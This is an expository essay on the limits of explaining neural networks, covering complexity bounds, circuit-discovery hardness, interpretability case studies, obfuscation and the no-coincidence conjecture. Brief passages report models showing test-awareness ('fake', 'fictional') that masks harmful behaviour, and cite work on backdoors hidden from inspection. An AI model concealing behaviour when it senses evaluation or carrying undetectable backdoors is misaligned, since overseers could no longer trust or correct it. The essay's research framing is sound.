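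This example also undermines Rao's conclusion that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error. His proof assumes that the unavoidable error grows as a network becomes more complicated, but the smallest gap between two outputs doesn't depend on how complicated the network is. He is right, though, that a law requiring "full explainability" should specify how much error it allows.

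### Why counting weights is misleading

The number of weights in a network, often used as a measure of its complexity, gives only an upper limit. A program can store the weights and run the network, so K(f) is at most the total length of the weights plus a little for the instructions. With 16 bits per weight, a network needs at least about 65,000 weights to compute a typical random function of 20 binary digits.

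A network's size does not set a lower limit on the length of an accurate explanation. For example, we can take a small network that computes parity and add a million units whose outputs the next layer multiplies by zero. The new network has far more weights but still computes parity.

Trained networks rarely contain such obvious padding, but they do have redundancy. For example, we can reorder the units in a layer, along with their weights, without changing any output. Specifying the order of 1,000 units takes about 8,500 bits. Networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, also have many more weights than their one-line task requires.

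### Smooth functions and nearby inputs

Many networks take measurements as inputs, and their outputs change gradually. A function is *L-Lipschitz* if moving the input by a distance r never changes the output by more than Lr. For functions of d numbers between 0 and 1, Rao divides the input space into small cubes and records the output at the centre of each. To keep the error below δ, he needs at least L√d/(2δ) cubes along each side. With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, the total is 5 cubes for one input number, 10,000 for four and about 6.6 × 10²⁰ for sixteen.

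The length of this explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but this is again an upper limit, and many smooth functions need far less. The average of sixteen numbers, for example, is a smooth function that we can describe in one line. Rao also offers a lower limit, but his proof assumes that every function varies as much as it could, and a constant function is a counterexample.

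A counting argument shows that some smooth functions need enormous explanations. If a function takes sixteen numbers as input, we can divide the range of each number into four, which splits the input space into 4¹⁶ cubes, about 4.3 billion. We then put a bump of height 0.125 in each cube, pointing up or down at random. Two functions that differ in at least one bump are 0.25 apart there, so no explanation can be within 0.1 of both. Each function therefore needs its own explanation, and most of these must be about 4.3 billion bits long. However, a network trained on real data is unlikely to be this random.

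Real inputs also tend to occupy a small part of the space. Rao gives the example of inputs of 1,000 numbers each that lie close to a 10-dimensional surface. The exponent in his upper limit is then 10 instead of 1,000, but the explanation may fail on inputs away from that surface.

An explanation can be shorter still if it only has to cover inputs close to a particular one. Within a distance δ/L of that input, the output changes by at most δ, so a single number is enough. Larger neighbourhoods generally need a long table of values again. Rao argues that explanations stay nearly as short there, because a program can work out which small region an input belongs to and return the right value without listing all the values, but the program still has to get those values from somewhere. The single-number explanation is also nearly uninformative. A bank could accurately tell a rejected applicant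 that almost identical people would get almost the same score, but that wouldn't give a reason for the score.

### Must a good network have a long explanation?

Rao's theorem doesn't show that a network has to be complicated to do its task well. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove that if an AI system performs well in a complex environment, no explanation of it can be both completely faithful and short enough to interpret.

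A good language model gives a high probability to the text that actually occurs, so anyone with an exact description of the model could use it to compress that text. If the text has no short description, the model can't have one either.

Suppose a network correctly gives the birth dates of a million people born in the same century. Each date takes about 15 bits, so an exact description of the network's answers needs about 15 million bits. But "it has memorised the dates and looks up each name" is a short account of how the network works. Most people would find this account more informative than the list of dates, but it would not be an explanation under Rao's definition, because it doesn't produce any dates.

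### The recipe as a description

In 2019 Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording suggested looking for a short description of a network in how it is built and trained. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but after training the network has millions of weights. They argue that the code is much easier to understand than the trained network, and conjecture that the same is true of brains. On this view, the short description consists of the network's architecture, training data and learning rule.

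With the random numbers used in training, this recipe specifies the network completely. But it is short only if we don't count the data. Suppose a network has 25 million weights of four bytes each and learned from a million photographs of 100 kilobytes each. The weights take up 100 megabytes and the photographs 100 gigabytes, so the recipe is a thousand times longer than the network it produces. For a network that learns chess by playing against itself, the recipe is short even when we count the data, because the rules of chess and the learning rule generate all of it. Such a network might be logically deep, since computing its weights from the recipe takes so much computation.

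The training recipe can explain why a network recognises dogs. The training photographs included labelled dogs, and gradient descent reduced the network's errors on them. But the recipe doesn't explain why the network mistook one particular dog for a wolf. To check directly whether certain photographs caused the mistake, we can remove them and train the network again.

*What Does It Mean to Understand?* (Ierusalem and Senin, 2019) disagrees with much of Lillicrap and Kording's paper and proposes a stricter test. If someone claims that the best model for a task has 100 layers, a person who understands neural networks should be able to reply that 101 would be better. Engineers who choose recipes by trial and error would fail this test. So would someone who knew exactly how one trained network worked, even though that is also a kind of understanding.

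### How hard is it to find a circuit?

To explain a particular answer, researchers often look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that carries out an identifiable piece of its computation. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, studied how much computation this search requires. They define a circuit as any set of neurons together with the connections between them. They showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network has a circuit of at most *u* neurons that produces the same output as the whole network on a given input. It is also NP-hard to find a circuit that does so on every possible input.

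One of their proofs turns the puzzle of finding k people in a group who all know each other into a network. The network has a neuron for each person, a neuron for each pair who know each other, one input and one output. We can set the weights so that a pair's neuron is active only if both people's neurons are, and the output is 1 only if at least k(k − 1)/2 pair neurons are active.

For k = 4, the output needs six active pairs. A circuit of 12 neurons can hold the input, the output, six pairs and four people. Four people include six pairs who know each other only if everyone in the group knows everyone else, so such a circuit exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore give a fast way to solve this puzzle for any k, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

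Finding a nearly smallest circuit is also hard. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest size, and such methods can't always get as close as we like in percentage terms. Under further standard assumptions, Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of method that are right most of the time. These results don't exclude a weaker guarantee, such as a circuit at most ten times the smallest size.

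In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) extended the analysis to other questions. In the table, "hard" means at least as hard as an NP-hard problem or the same problem with its yes and no answers swapped, and "open" means they left the question unresolved.

| Question | For given inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
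| Is there a small circuit that gives the same output by itself? | Hard | Harder still |
| Can removing a few neurons change the output? | Hard | Hard |
| Can copying a few neurons' values from another input's run produce that input's answer? | Hard | Hard |
| Which neurons are active for one set of inputs but not for another? | Feasible | Open |
| Which circuit gives the same output but fails if we remove one known neuron? | Feasible | Open |
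| Does the output survive the removal of any neurons from a chosen group? | Feasible if the group is small | Feasible if the group and the number of input neurons are small |

Finding a small circuit stays hard even in networks with few layers, but we can answer some less demanding questions. To find the neurons that respond to pictures of dogs but not cats, we can run all the pictures and check each neuron. To find a circuit with at least one neuron it needs, we can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. This takes at most one run per neuron, but the circuit may contain many neurons it doesn't need. To learn whether an output depends on any of 20 particular neurons, we can test every combination of them in about a million runs.

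A popular automated method removes parts of a network one at a time when they have little effect. Adolfi and colleagues suggest it often works because it solves the easier problem of finding a circuit with at least one essential part. This would also explain why some circuits seem right on the test inputs but fail on others.

### Are trained networks hard cases?

These theorems concern the worst case. Nobody trained the network in the puzzle about people who know each other, and its weights encode a problem already known to be hard. Unless P = NP, no fast method works for every network, but the theorems don't rule out one that works for the networks gradient descent usually produces.

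Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easier to find. They think the evidence is against this, because current methods often disagree with each other or find circuits that don't reproduce the network's behaviour. That evidence is fairly weak, because a method can also fail if it is badly designed or if the network has no small circuit for the task.

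As with the Rule 30 cipher, a link to an NP-hard problem doesn't guarantee that typical cases are hard. Adolfi and colleagues note that researchers can translate several of the hard questions about given inputs into large logic puzzles. Programs for solving such puzzles work well on many practical problems. Research on search methods continues, for example in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which is about automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

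The smallest circuit may not be what we want. A network that answers yes or no has only two possible outputs, so a few neurons could give the right answer on one input for reasons unrelated to how the whole network works. And if we knew that a network counts the 1s in its input and checks whether the total is odd, we would understand it well without knowing whether it would still work with three fewer neurons.

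### Are the valuable capabilities the unexplainable ones?

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that advanced AI systems cannot accurately explain some of their decisions, and that people would not understand some of the explanations these systems can give. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes a stronger claim about large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots.

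Cheng argues by contradiction, taking a full explanation of a language model to be a set of human-readable rules that describe its behaviour on all inputs. Such rules would amount to an expert system, a kind of program popular in the 1980s that applied if-then rules taken from human experts. But expert systems are much less capable than language models, so the rules can't describe everything the model does. Cheng concludes that a model's valuable capabilities are exactly those that such rules can't capture.

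The failure of handwritten expert systems doesn't show that every possible expert system would fail. A complete set of rules for a language model would be a new expert system, and by assumption it would be as capable as the model. The model's weights and the instructions for multiplying and adding them already form a complete set of discrete rules, but it is far too long for a person to read. The argument against readable rules therefore needs a proof that every complete set is too long. The history of expert systems doesn't provide that proof, and Suzuki and Wang's theorem is a better starting point.

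Even such a proof would not show that a network's useful behaviour is the part that cannot be explained. In the parity function with a million exceptions, one line describes the useful behaviour, and almost all of the 41 million bits describe the exceptions. Much of a language model's full description could likewise cover its mistakes and its odd responses to meaningless text.

Cheng also argues that the obstacle is structure rather than length, because skilled behaviour depends on many continuous quantities that affect one another, while language and logic are made of separate symbols. But Newton's laws use a few lines of symbols to describe planets that continuously pull on one another. A network on a digital computer also isn't truly continuous, because each of its numbers has finitely many digits.

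Cheng rejects the idea that an AI system could produce the explanation instead, partly because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove every truth about arithmetic. The theorem doesn't prevent a system from containing a complete description of itself, and programmers have long written programs that print their own code. Cheng also objects that if a larger system explained a smaller network, we would then have to explain the larger system. But we could test the explanation by intervening on the smaller network, without explaining the larger system.

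Cheng accepts that partial explanations are valuable and wants researchers to use them to reduce the most dangerous blind spots. Cheng also recommends limiting what AI systems can do, instead of relying on training them to behave well. This advice doesn't depend on the proof. Banks, for example, limit what employees can do alone, even when the bank knows them well.

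## How much of what trained networks compute has been explained?

The hardness results of Adolfi and colleagues concern the worst case among all possible networks. Other researchers have analysed networks that were trained by gradient descent. One of their most complete explanations is of a small transformer that does arithmetic.

### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

On a clock with 113 hours, 50 + 80 = 17, because 130 is one full circuit plus 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this kind of addition. It learned from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and eventually got nearly all the other pairs right too.

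The network turns each number a into angles, one of which is 14a/113 of a full turn. For 50, that is 700/113 turns, or 22/113 of a turn once we drop the whole turns. For 80, it is 103/113. The two angles add up to 125/113, or 12/113 of a turn, which is also the angle for 17.

The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine. It combines two angles with the school formula cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and the matching formula for sines. Each possible answer c then gets a score of about

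$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\},$$

where the numbers α_k set how much each frequency k counts. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. With k = 14 alone, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, so a little noise could put them ahead. But a wrong answer that does well at one frequency does badly at others. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

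To test whether the network depends on the sines and cosines found in its weights, Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from its scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the loss much higher. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest was slightly harmful noise. They also found that 433 of the network's 512 neurons closely followed a formula with a single frequency. When they replaced those neurons' values with the formula's, the loss rose by only 3% and the accuracy did not change.

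"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" describes its network as fully reverse-engineered. That is a fair description of how well we understand why the network's answers are right, but it is a little generous for the exact scores, because the paper's formula leaves 5% of their variation unexplained and 79 neurons don't fit the simple pattern.

The explanation also showed why the network's accuracy on new pairs jumped suddenly during training, an effect known as *grokking*. The network first memorised its training examples, and the jump came only after about 10,000 passes through them. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network could do with the five frequencies alone and found that the rotation method had been developing gradually since about pass 1,400. Accuracy jumped later, while training was removing the memorised answers.

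*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that Fourier transforms, which split a pattern into frequencies, are specific to modular addition, so the explanation of that task may not carry over to others. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) judged that it was still challenging to fully understand how transformers do even modular addition, particularly at a theoretical level.

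Multiplication on the same clock seemed harder to explain. Networks learned it, but their weights seemed to use all the frequencies at once, and *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) expected an exact analysis of such tasks to be challenging. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the weights looked this complicated because the analysis had ordered the numbers by size. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 on this clock, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 81 is 3⁴ and 7 is 3⁸, so 81 × 7 is 3¹², which is 2. When the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent instead, only a few frequencies remained, and they could see that the network had turned multiplication into addition.

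### Testing an explanation with a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested explanations of a network by using them to prove how accurate it is. A better explanation allows a shorter proof of the same guarantee.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks use *attention*, the part of a transformer that moves information from one token to another. On average, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and the network copies whatever gets the most attention into its answer. If the input is 41, 40, 40 and 40, the 41 still gets about 53% of the attention.

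A proof here is a calculation on the network's weights plus a general argument that the result can never exceed the network's true accuracy. The table gives averages over the 151 networks for three of the 102 strategies that Gross and colleagues tried.

| How the proof works | Accuracy it guarantees | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
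| Separate the network into three parts and check each by brute force | 95.31% | about 34 million |
| Use the whole explanation | 70.2% | about 2 million |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. This is a real shortcut, but only for the coarse question of how often the network is right.

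The third proof loses much more because it must allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation leaves out 20 small errors, each of size at most 1. If the errors are unrelated, they will usually add up to about 4 or 5, but a proof that includes no information about them must allow for a total of 20. Gross and colleagues call such errors "structureless" and consider them a key challenge for the method. Some of their other short proofs guaranteed an accuracy of practically zero, even though the networks were almost always right.

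*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) values compact proofs because they test accuracy and simplicity together. But an explanation could be right about nearly every input people actually use and still not produce a useful guarantee. Nobody can check a proof about a large language model against brute force either, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens.

### Tracing one answer in a language model

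Single neurons in a language model often respond to many unrelated things, so researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, look for other units to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to imitate the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. Its units, called *features*, are often easier to interpret than neurons. One responds to the word "digital", for instance, and another makes the output "DAG" more likely. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has up to 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token.

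For a single prompt, the researchers then draw an *attribution graph*. Its nodes include the active features, and each arrow between features shows how strongly one contributes to a later one. This strength is the first feature's activity multiplied by its weight on the second.

One of their graphs traces how Haiku computes 36 + 59, which it does quite differently from the method taught in school. Some features respond to the last digits, 6 and 9, and activate others that make answers ending in 5 more likely. Other features represent a rough estimate of the sum, around 92. The answer that fits both is 95.

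The researchers tested the graph by reversing the activity of some features. When they reversed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. The explanation correctly predicted the kind of change but not always the exact answer.

To test how much of the computation such graphs capture, the researchers also ran an imitation of a smaller, 18-layer model by itself. It chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test left out prompts where the original was wrong or at least 80% confident, so the share might be higher on easier text.

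To study a single prompt, researchers correct the imitation so that it matches the original exactly. The corrections appear in the graph as *error nodes*, which influence the output but are unexplained. In one representative graph for the smaller model, about 61% of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt by way of features, and the rest began at error nodes. When Haiku was given a request for malware disguised with scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why it refused.

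In a companion study of Haiku, the researchers felt that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even these explanations are partial, because the graphs are too large to read whole. The researchers remove about 90% of the nodes, which loses about 20% of what the graph explains, then group similar features by hand and describe the most interesting paths.

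The method also takes the network's attention as given. If someone asks which year the Second World War ended and offers three choices, with 1945 as B, the graph shows that Haiku picks B because the network has marked B as correct, but not how it identified 1945 as correct. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addressed this gap with a way to explain attention in terms of features. Researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended the graphs, according to Neuronpedia, a website for studying networks' features.

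The imitation may also compute the right values in a different way from the original network. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by making the same change in both and comparing the effects. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore useful for forming hypotheses about how a network works, but each hypothesis needs its own test.

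### Networks trained to be readable

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to explain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of the weights to be zero. In their sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

Researchers trained sparse networks, in which most weights are zero, on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it while the activity of the rest of the network was held at its average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense networks that predicted code equally well.

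One task is to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Attention then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. Without this circuit, the network does the task badly.

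A second circuit decides whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and chooses two if the average is high enough. This explanation predicts that the network will mistake a long nested list for a short simple one, because two opening brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20. The network did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense networks of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could also make the sparse network add too many closing brackets.

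This is some of the best evidence that we can learn something new from a circuit. The researchers used it to find a failure they had not seen before, and the failure also occurred outside the unusual network they had studied.

However, sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of the same ability. For a network of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger networks improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They say their method will not produce a full explanation of the most capable models.

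The researchers also chose the three circuits they examined by hand because these seemed simple, and each still took about a day's work. The main parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 such connections, and the components the researchers left out of their simplified account add another 1,217.

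*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse transformers can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models. But the same weight can play different roles in many circuits, so a list of explained weights would not by itself explain how the network works.

### Reading words that the network doesn't write

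Researchers can also look for a coarse summary of what a network is doing, without trying to explain most of its mechanism. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, takes this approach, using a tool called the *Jacobian lens*.

At each token, every layer of a transformer produces a list of numbers, h. The lens measures how a small change to the list at layer ℓ affects the final layer's list, both at that token and at later ones. It averages these effects over a thousand prompts:

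$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}.$$

Multiplying h_ℓ by J_ℓ and applying the network's usual last step gives a ranked list of words that the layer's current state would, on average, make the network more likely to produce sooner or later. The averaging separates a general tendency to mention something from the effect of one particular prompt.

In one example, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting deeply. It wrote the numbers, but the lens also showed "halfway" and "done", words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

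These words seem to matter for only some kinds of computation. When the researchers suppressed this part of the network's activity, the model still wrote fluently but did worse at more complex reasoning. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens, and removing the activity behind them sometimes revealed harmful behaviour.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this with the way people have access to their plans but not to the brain processes that adjust their posture. The comparison is about how information is used, and the paper takes no position on whether the model has experiences.

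The lens explains only a small part of the network. Most features lie outside the space it describes, and its word lists are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. In its basic form, it also misses concepts that take more than one token to write. It can show that the idea of "halfway" is available at some layer, but not how earlier layers computed that the count had reached the middle.

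### Is full reverse engineering the wrong goal?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that researchers have sought the wrong kind of explanation. They say that years of attempts to explain networks through their internal mechanisms have given no insight into AI behaviour. They compare networks to other complex systems that are hard to explain in terms of their parts.

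They were writing shortly after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for more of this research and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. They contrast his optimism with a decision at Google DeepMind, which their newsletter describes as giving its work on mechanistic interpretability a lower priority. The version on AI Frontiers' website says only that researchers there were giving a lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a method that splits a network's activity into features. This narrower claim is much weaker evidence against his optimism, since a team can lose faith in one method without giving up on the goal.

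Supporters reply that they don't need to understand every neuron, because they work with features and circuits. In their contribution to Neuronpedia, Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath also compare networks to complex systems, but they draw the opposite conclusion. Biologists have explained many of the mechanisms in living organisms, even though nobody designed them. A doctor can understand how insulin lowers blood sugar without a model of every cell.

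The comparison with complex systems is therefore a good reason not to expect a complete account, but we can still look for partial ones. The claim that there has been no insight is too strong now that Gao and colleagues have used a bracket circuit to predict a failure in ordinary networks. But that circuit does not come close to explaining how a chatbot writes a legal argument.

Some researchers have accepted more limited goals. Gao and colleagues suggest building a readable companion to a large model that covers only a narrow, important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests. This would save a lot of computation, but it would work only for problems that someone had thought to look for.

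Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, offer a useful standard for such partial accounts. They would reserve the word "emergence" for cases where a system has a new, coarser description that is much shorter than the detailed one and still predicts what the system does, so a sudden jump in a test score isn't enough. By this standard, the addition network is interesting because five frequencies could replace more than 200,000 weights, not because its accuracy jumped.

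We should not expect every network to have a simple description. In a gas, complicated behaviour comes from many similar molecules following the same few laws, which Krakauer and colleagues call "knowledge-out" emergence. Language models are "knowledge-in" systems, because training adjusts each weight individually to fit an enormous amount of text. A language model can still have a short description, but only if there is structure in what it learned, and some of what it learned, such as people's birthdays, has very little.

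### Irreducible or unfinished?

No single percentage meaningfully measures how much researchers have explained. Even the figures for Anthropic's graphs measure different things, with 50% referring to next tokens, 61% to influence within one graph, and a quarter to prompts whose graphs researchers found satisfying. Researchers can account for nearly all the behaviour of small networks trained on one simple task. In large language models, they can explain some steps in some answers, usually well enough to predict the direction of a change but not its exact result.

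What remains unexplained is not good evidence of computational irreducibility. Networks that multiply seemed to have no simple structure until someone arranged the numbers differently. The first attribution graphs could not explain attention, but researchers had a method for doing so within months. Both gaps came from the tools rather than the networks. A forward pass is also short, so the main difficulty was never the lack of a faster way to compute its output.

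Accurate explanations may be extremely long. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that makes Haiku write "during". They wrote twelve prompts that all led to this word, but no single feature was active for all of them. Larger sets of features reproduced the network more accurately, but each feature tended to cover fewer situations. If this continues, explanations could become harder to read as they become more accurate.

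Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". So far, nobody has shown that a language model does any particular task this way.

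## Where does comparing a network to a cipher help, and where does it mislead?

SHA-256 is a *hash function*, a published procedure that turns any file into a string of 256 bits. Anyone can run it and see every operation, most of which only shift, combine or add short strings of bits. Yet nobody can explain why a particular file's hash begins with a 0 except by going through the calculation. Bitcoin depends on this. Its "miners" compete to find data whose hash starts with a long run of 0s, and the best known method is to try one input after another.

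A neural network can seem like a cipher because engineers can read every weight and still not know why it gave an answer. The comparison is accurate for some networks that a person could build by hand, but much less so for trained ones.

### A network that computes a pseudorandom function

In 1984 Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to turn a pseudorandom generator into a *pseudorandom function*. Suppose the generator stretches a 128-bit key to 256 bits. The function reads its input one binary digit at a time. If the first digit is 0, it keeps the left half of the 256 bits, and if it is 1, the right half. It then feeds that half back into the generator and does the same with the next digit. After 128 digits, the function outputs the last half it kept.

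A table of this function would have 2¹²⁸ entries, but computing any one of them takes only 128 runs of the generator. If the generator is secure, no efficient test can distinguish the function from a table filled in by coin flips without the key, even if the tester chooses the inputs.

Small groups of neurons can act as the AND, OR and NOT gates of a computer chip, so an engineer can choose weights that make a network compute this pseudorandom function. For typical keys, the function has no simple pattern, such as the first digit of the output matching the first digit of the input 51% of the time. If it did, checking for the pattern would be an efficient way to distinguish the function from a random one, and the function would not be pseudorandom. So no method can find a simple pattern in the answers of every possible network.

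But we would still understand this network quite well. We know how the function works, and anyone who found the key in the weights would know everything about the network. We would only be unable to explain each output with a reason shorter than the calculation itself. The comparison with a cipher is useful because it shows that we can know how a network works without being able to give a short reason for each of its answers.

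### What a readable program can hide

The builder of such a network might want to stop anyone from finding the key in its weights. *Obfuscation* means rewriting a program so that it behaves the same way but is hard to understand. Ideally, the code would reveal nothing that one couldn't learn by running it. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program.

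A simplified version of the counterexample is a program that contains two long secret numbers, a and b, and has two modes. In the first mode, it prints b if the input is a, and 0 otherwise. In the second, it takes another program as input, runs it on a, and prints both secrets if the result is b. Someone who can only run the program has almost no chance of guessing what to enter. But someone who has its code, however scrambled, can give the first mode to the second and learn both secrets.

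Barak and colleagues also defined a weaker goal, *indistinguishability obfuscation*. If two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no efficient test should distinguish their obfuscated versions. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve this under assumptions that many cryptographers accept, although the method is far too slow for practical use. If we obfuscated a tidy network and a tangled one this way, and both had the same size and computed the same function, nobody could efficiently work out which was which. So complete access to a program doesn't guarantee that we can recover its design.

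In *Endogenous Interpretation*, Nappa (2026) distinguishes the work of running a program from the work of recognising what it does. Obfuscation can make recognition much harder while each run still takes little computation. It also destroys the programmer's names for things and other signs of the programmer's intent. A trained network never had these, which is one reason it can look obfuscated even though nobody tried to hide anything.

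Theorists have also shown that, under cryptographic assumptions, someone could hide behaviour in a model so that no efficient inspection would reliably detect it (for example, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*).

### The no-coincidence conjecture

Most mathematicians believe that all ten digits occur equally often in pi, although nobody has proved it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers suggests that they believe this because there is no apparent reason for one digit to occur more often than the others, so an imbalance would be an outrageous coincidence. His "no-coincidence principle" is that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it.

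A network that performs well is also very unusual, because it would perform far worse with nearly any random choice of weights. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI safety theory, believes that something in the network's structure must explain its good performance. The center's 2025 paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposed a precise conjecture about a simpler kind of system.

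The conjecture concerns *reversible circuits*, in which every output comes from exactly one input. Suppose a circuit turns 3n binary digits into another 3n digits. The surprising property is that no input ending in n zeros leads to an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs with this ending, and if the circuit behaved randomly, each would have a 2⁻ⁿ chance of leading to such an output. The chance that none of them does is about

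$$\left(1-2^{-n}\right)^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For n = 10, we would expect about 1,024 of the roughly one million inputs that end in zeros to give outputs that also end in zeros, and the chance that none do is less than one in 10⁴⁴⁴. Yet for some circuits, there is an obvious reason why none do. If a circuit changes every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0, an input that ends in zeros always gives an output that ends in ones.

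The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a fairly short hint. Every circuit with the surprising property has at least one hint that makes the program accept, while 99% of random circuits have none. The hint is supposed to point out the structure that explains the property. It doesn't have to be a proof, because the program may also accept some circuits that lack the property.

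If the figure were 100% instead of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. Roughly, NP = coNP means that for any type of puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, every puzzle with no solution has a short proof that it has none, which a computer can check quickly. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* (2025) shows that, with a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

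Some surprising facts are true just by luck. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center points out that 10 bits can specify about a thousand possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of being true, we should expect about ten to be true by luck. The conjecture is about coincidences too unlikely to explain this way.

If the conjecture is true, a suitable hint exists, but it might be extremely hard to find. A cipher's key is also hard to find, even though it is short and easy to check. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the hope of explaining a network's algorithms as training produces them. This could make the hint easier to find, because researchers could update an explanation after each small change to the weights.

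The Alignment Research Center also doesn't expect people to understand these explanations. It wants to use them in automatic checks, such as estimating the risk of rare failures. So the conjecture could be true, and useful for safety, even if nobody could follow the explanations.

In *refuting NCP*, an informal note, awestover expects the no-coincidence principle to hold for many compressible systems for uninteresting reasons but to fail in general. The Alignment Research Center says that if the principle is false, the center may lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and change direction.

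### What training cannot learn

A trained network can resemble a cipher only to a limited extent, because gradient descent fits the network to patterns in data, while people design ciphers to remove every usable pattern.

Suppose we train a network on examples of a pseudorandom function without giving it the key, then test whether it can predict the first bit of the output for 10,000 new inputs. If the outputs came from coin flips, the network would be right about half the time, and its chance of scoring at least 52% would be less than one in 10,000. If training regularly led to scores of at least 52%, then training and testing a network would be an efficient way to distinguish the function from coin flips. By definition, no efficient method can do this for a pseudorandom function.

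In 1989 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved limits on learning several classes of function, including shallow circuits of threshold gates, which resemble small neural networks. They showed that if problems such as factoring are hard, no efficient method can learn all such circuits from examples well enough to do even slightly better than guessing.

So if a network trained on examples is right about new inputs more often than chance, the function it learned isn't pseudorandom. But a network may be able to acquire a cipher in other ways. A chatbot that has read the published description of SHA-256 could write out the steps one by one.

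Networks also tend to compute simple functions. In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis gave small networks random weights and recorded which yes-or-no function of seven binary digits each one computed. Certain simple functions appeared again and again, even though there are 2¹²⁸ such functions and picking them at random would almost never give the same one twice.

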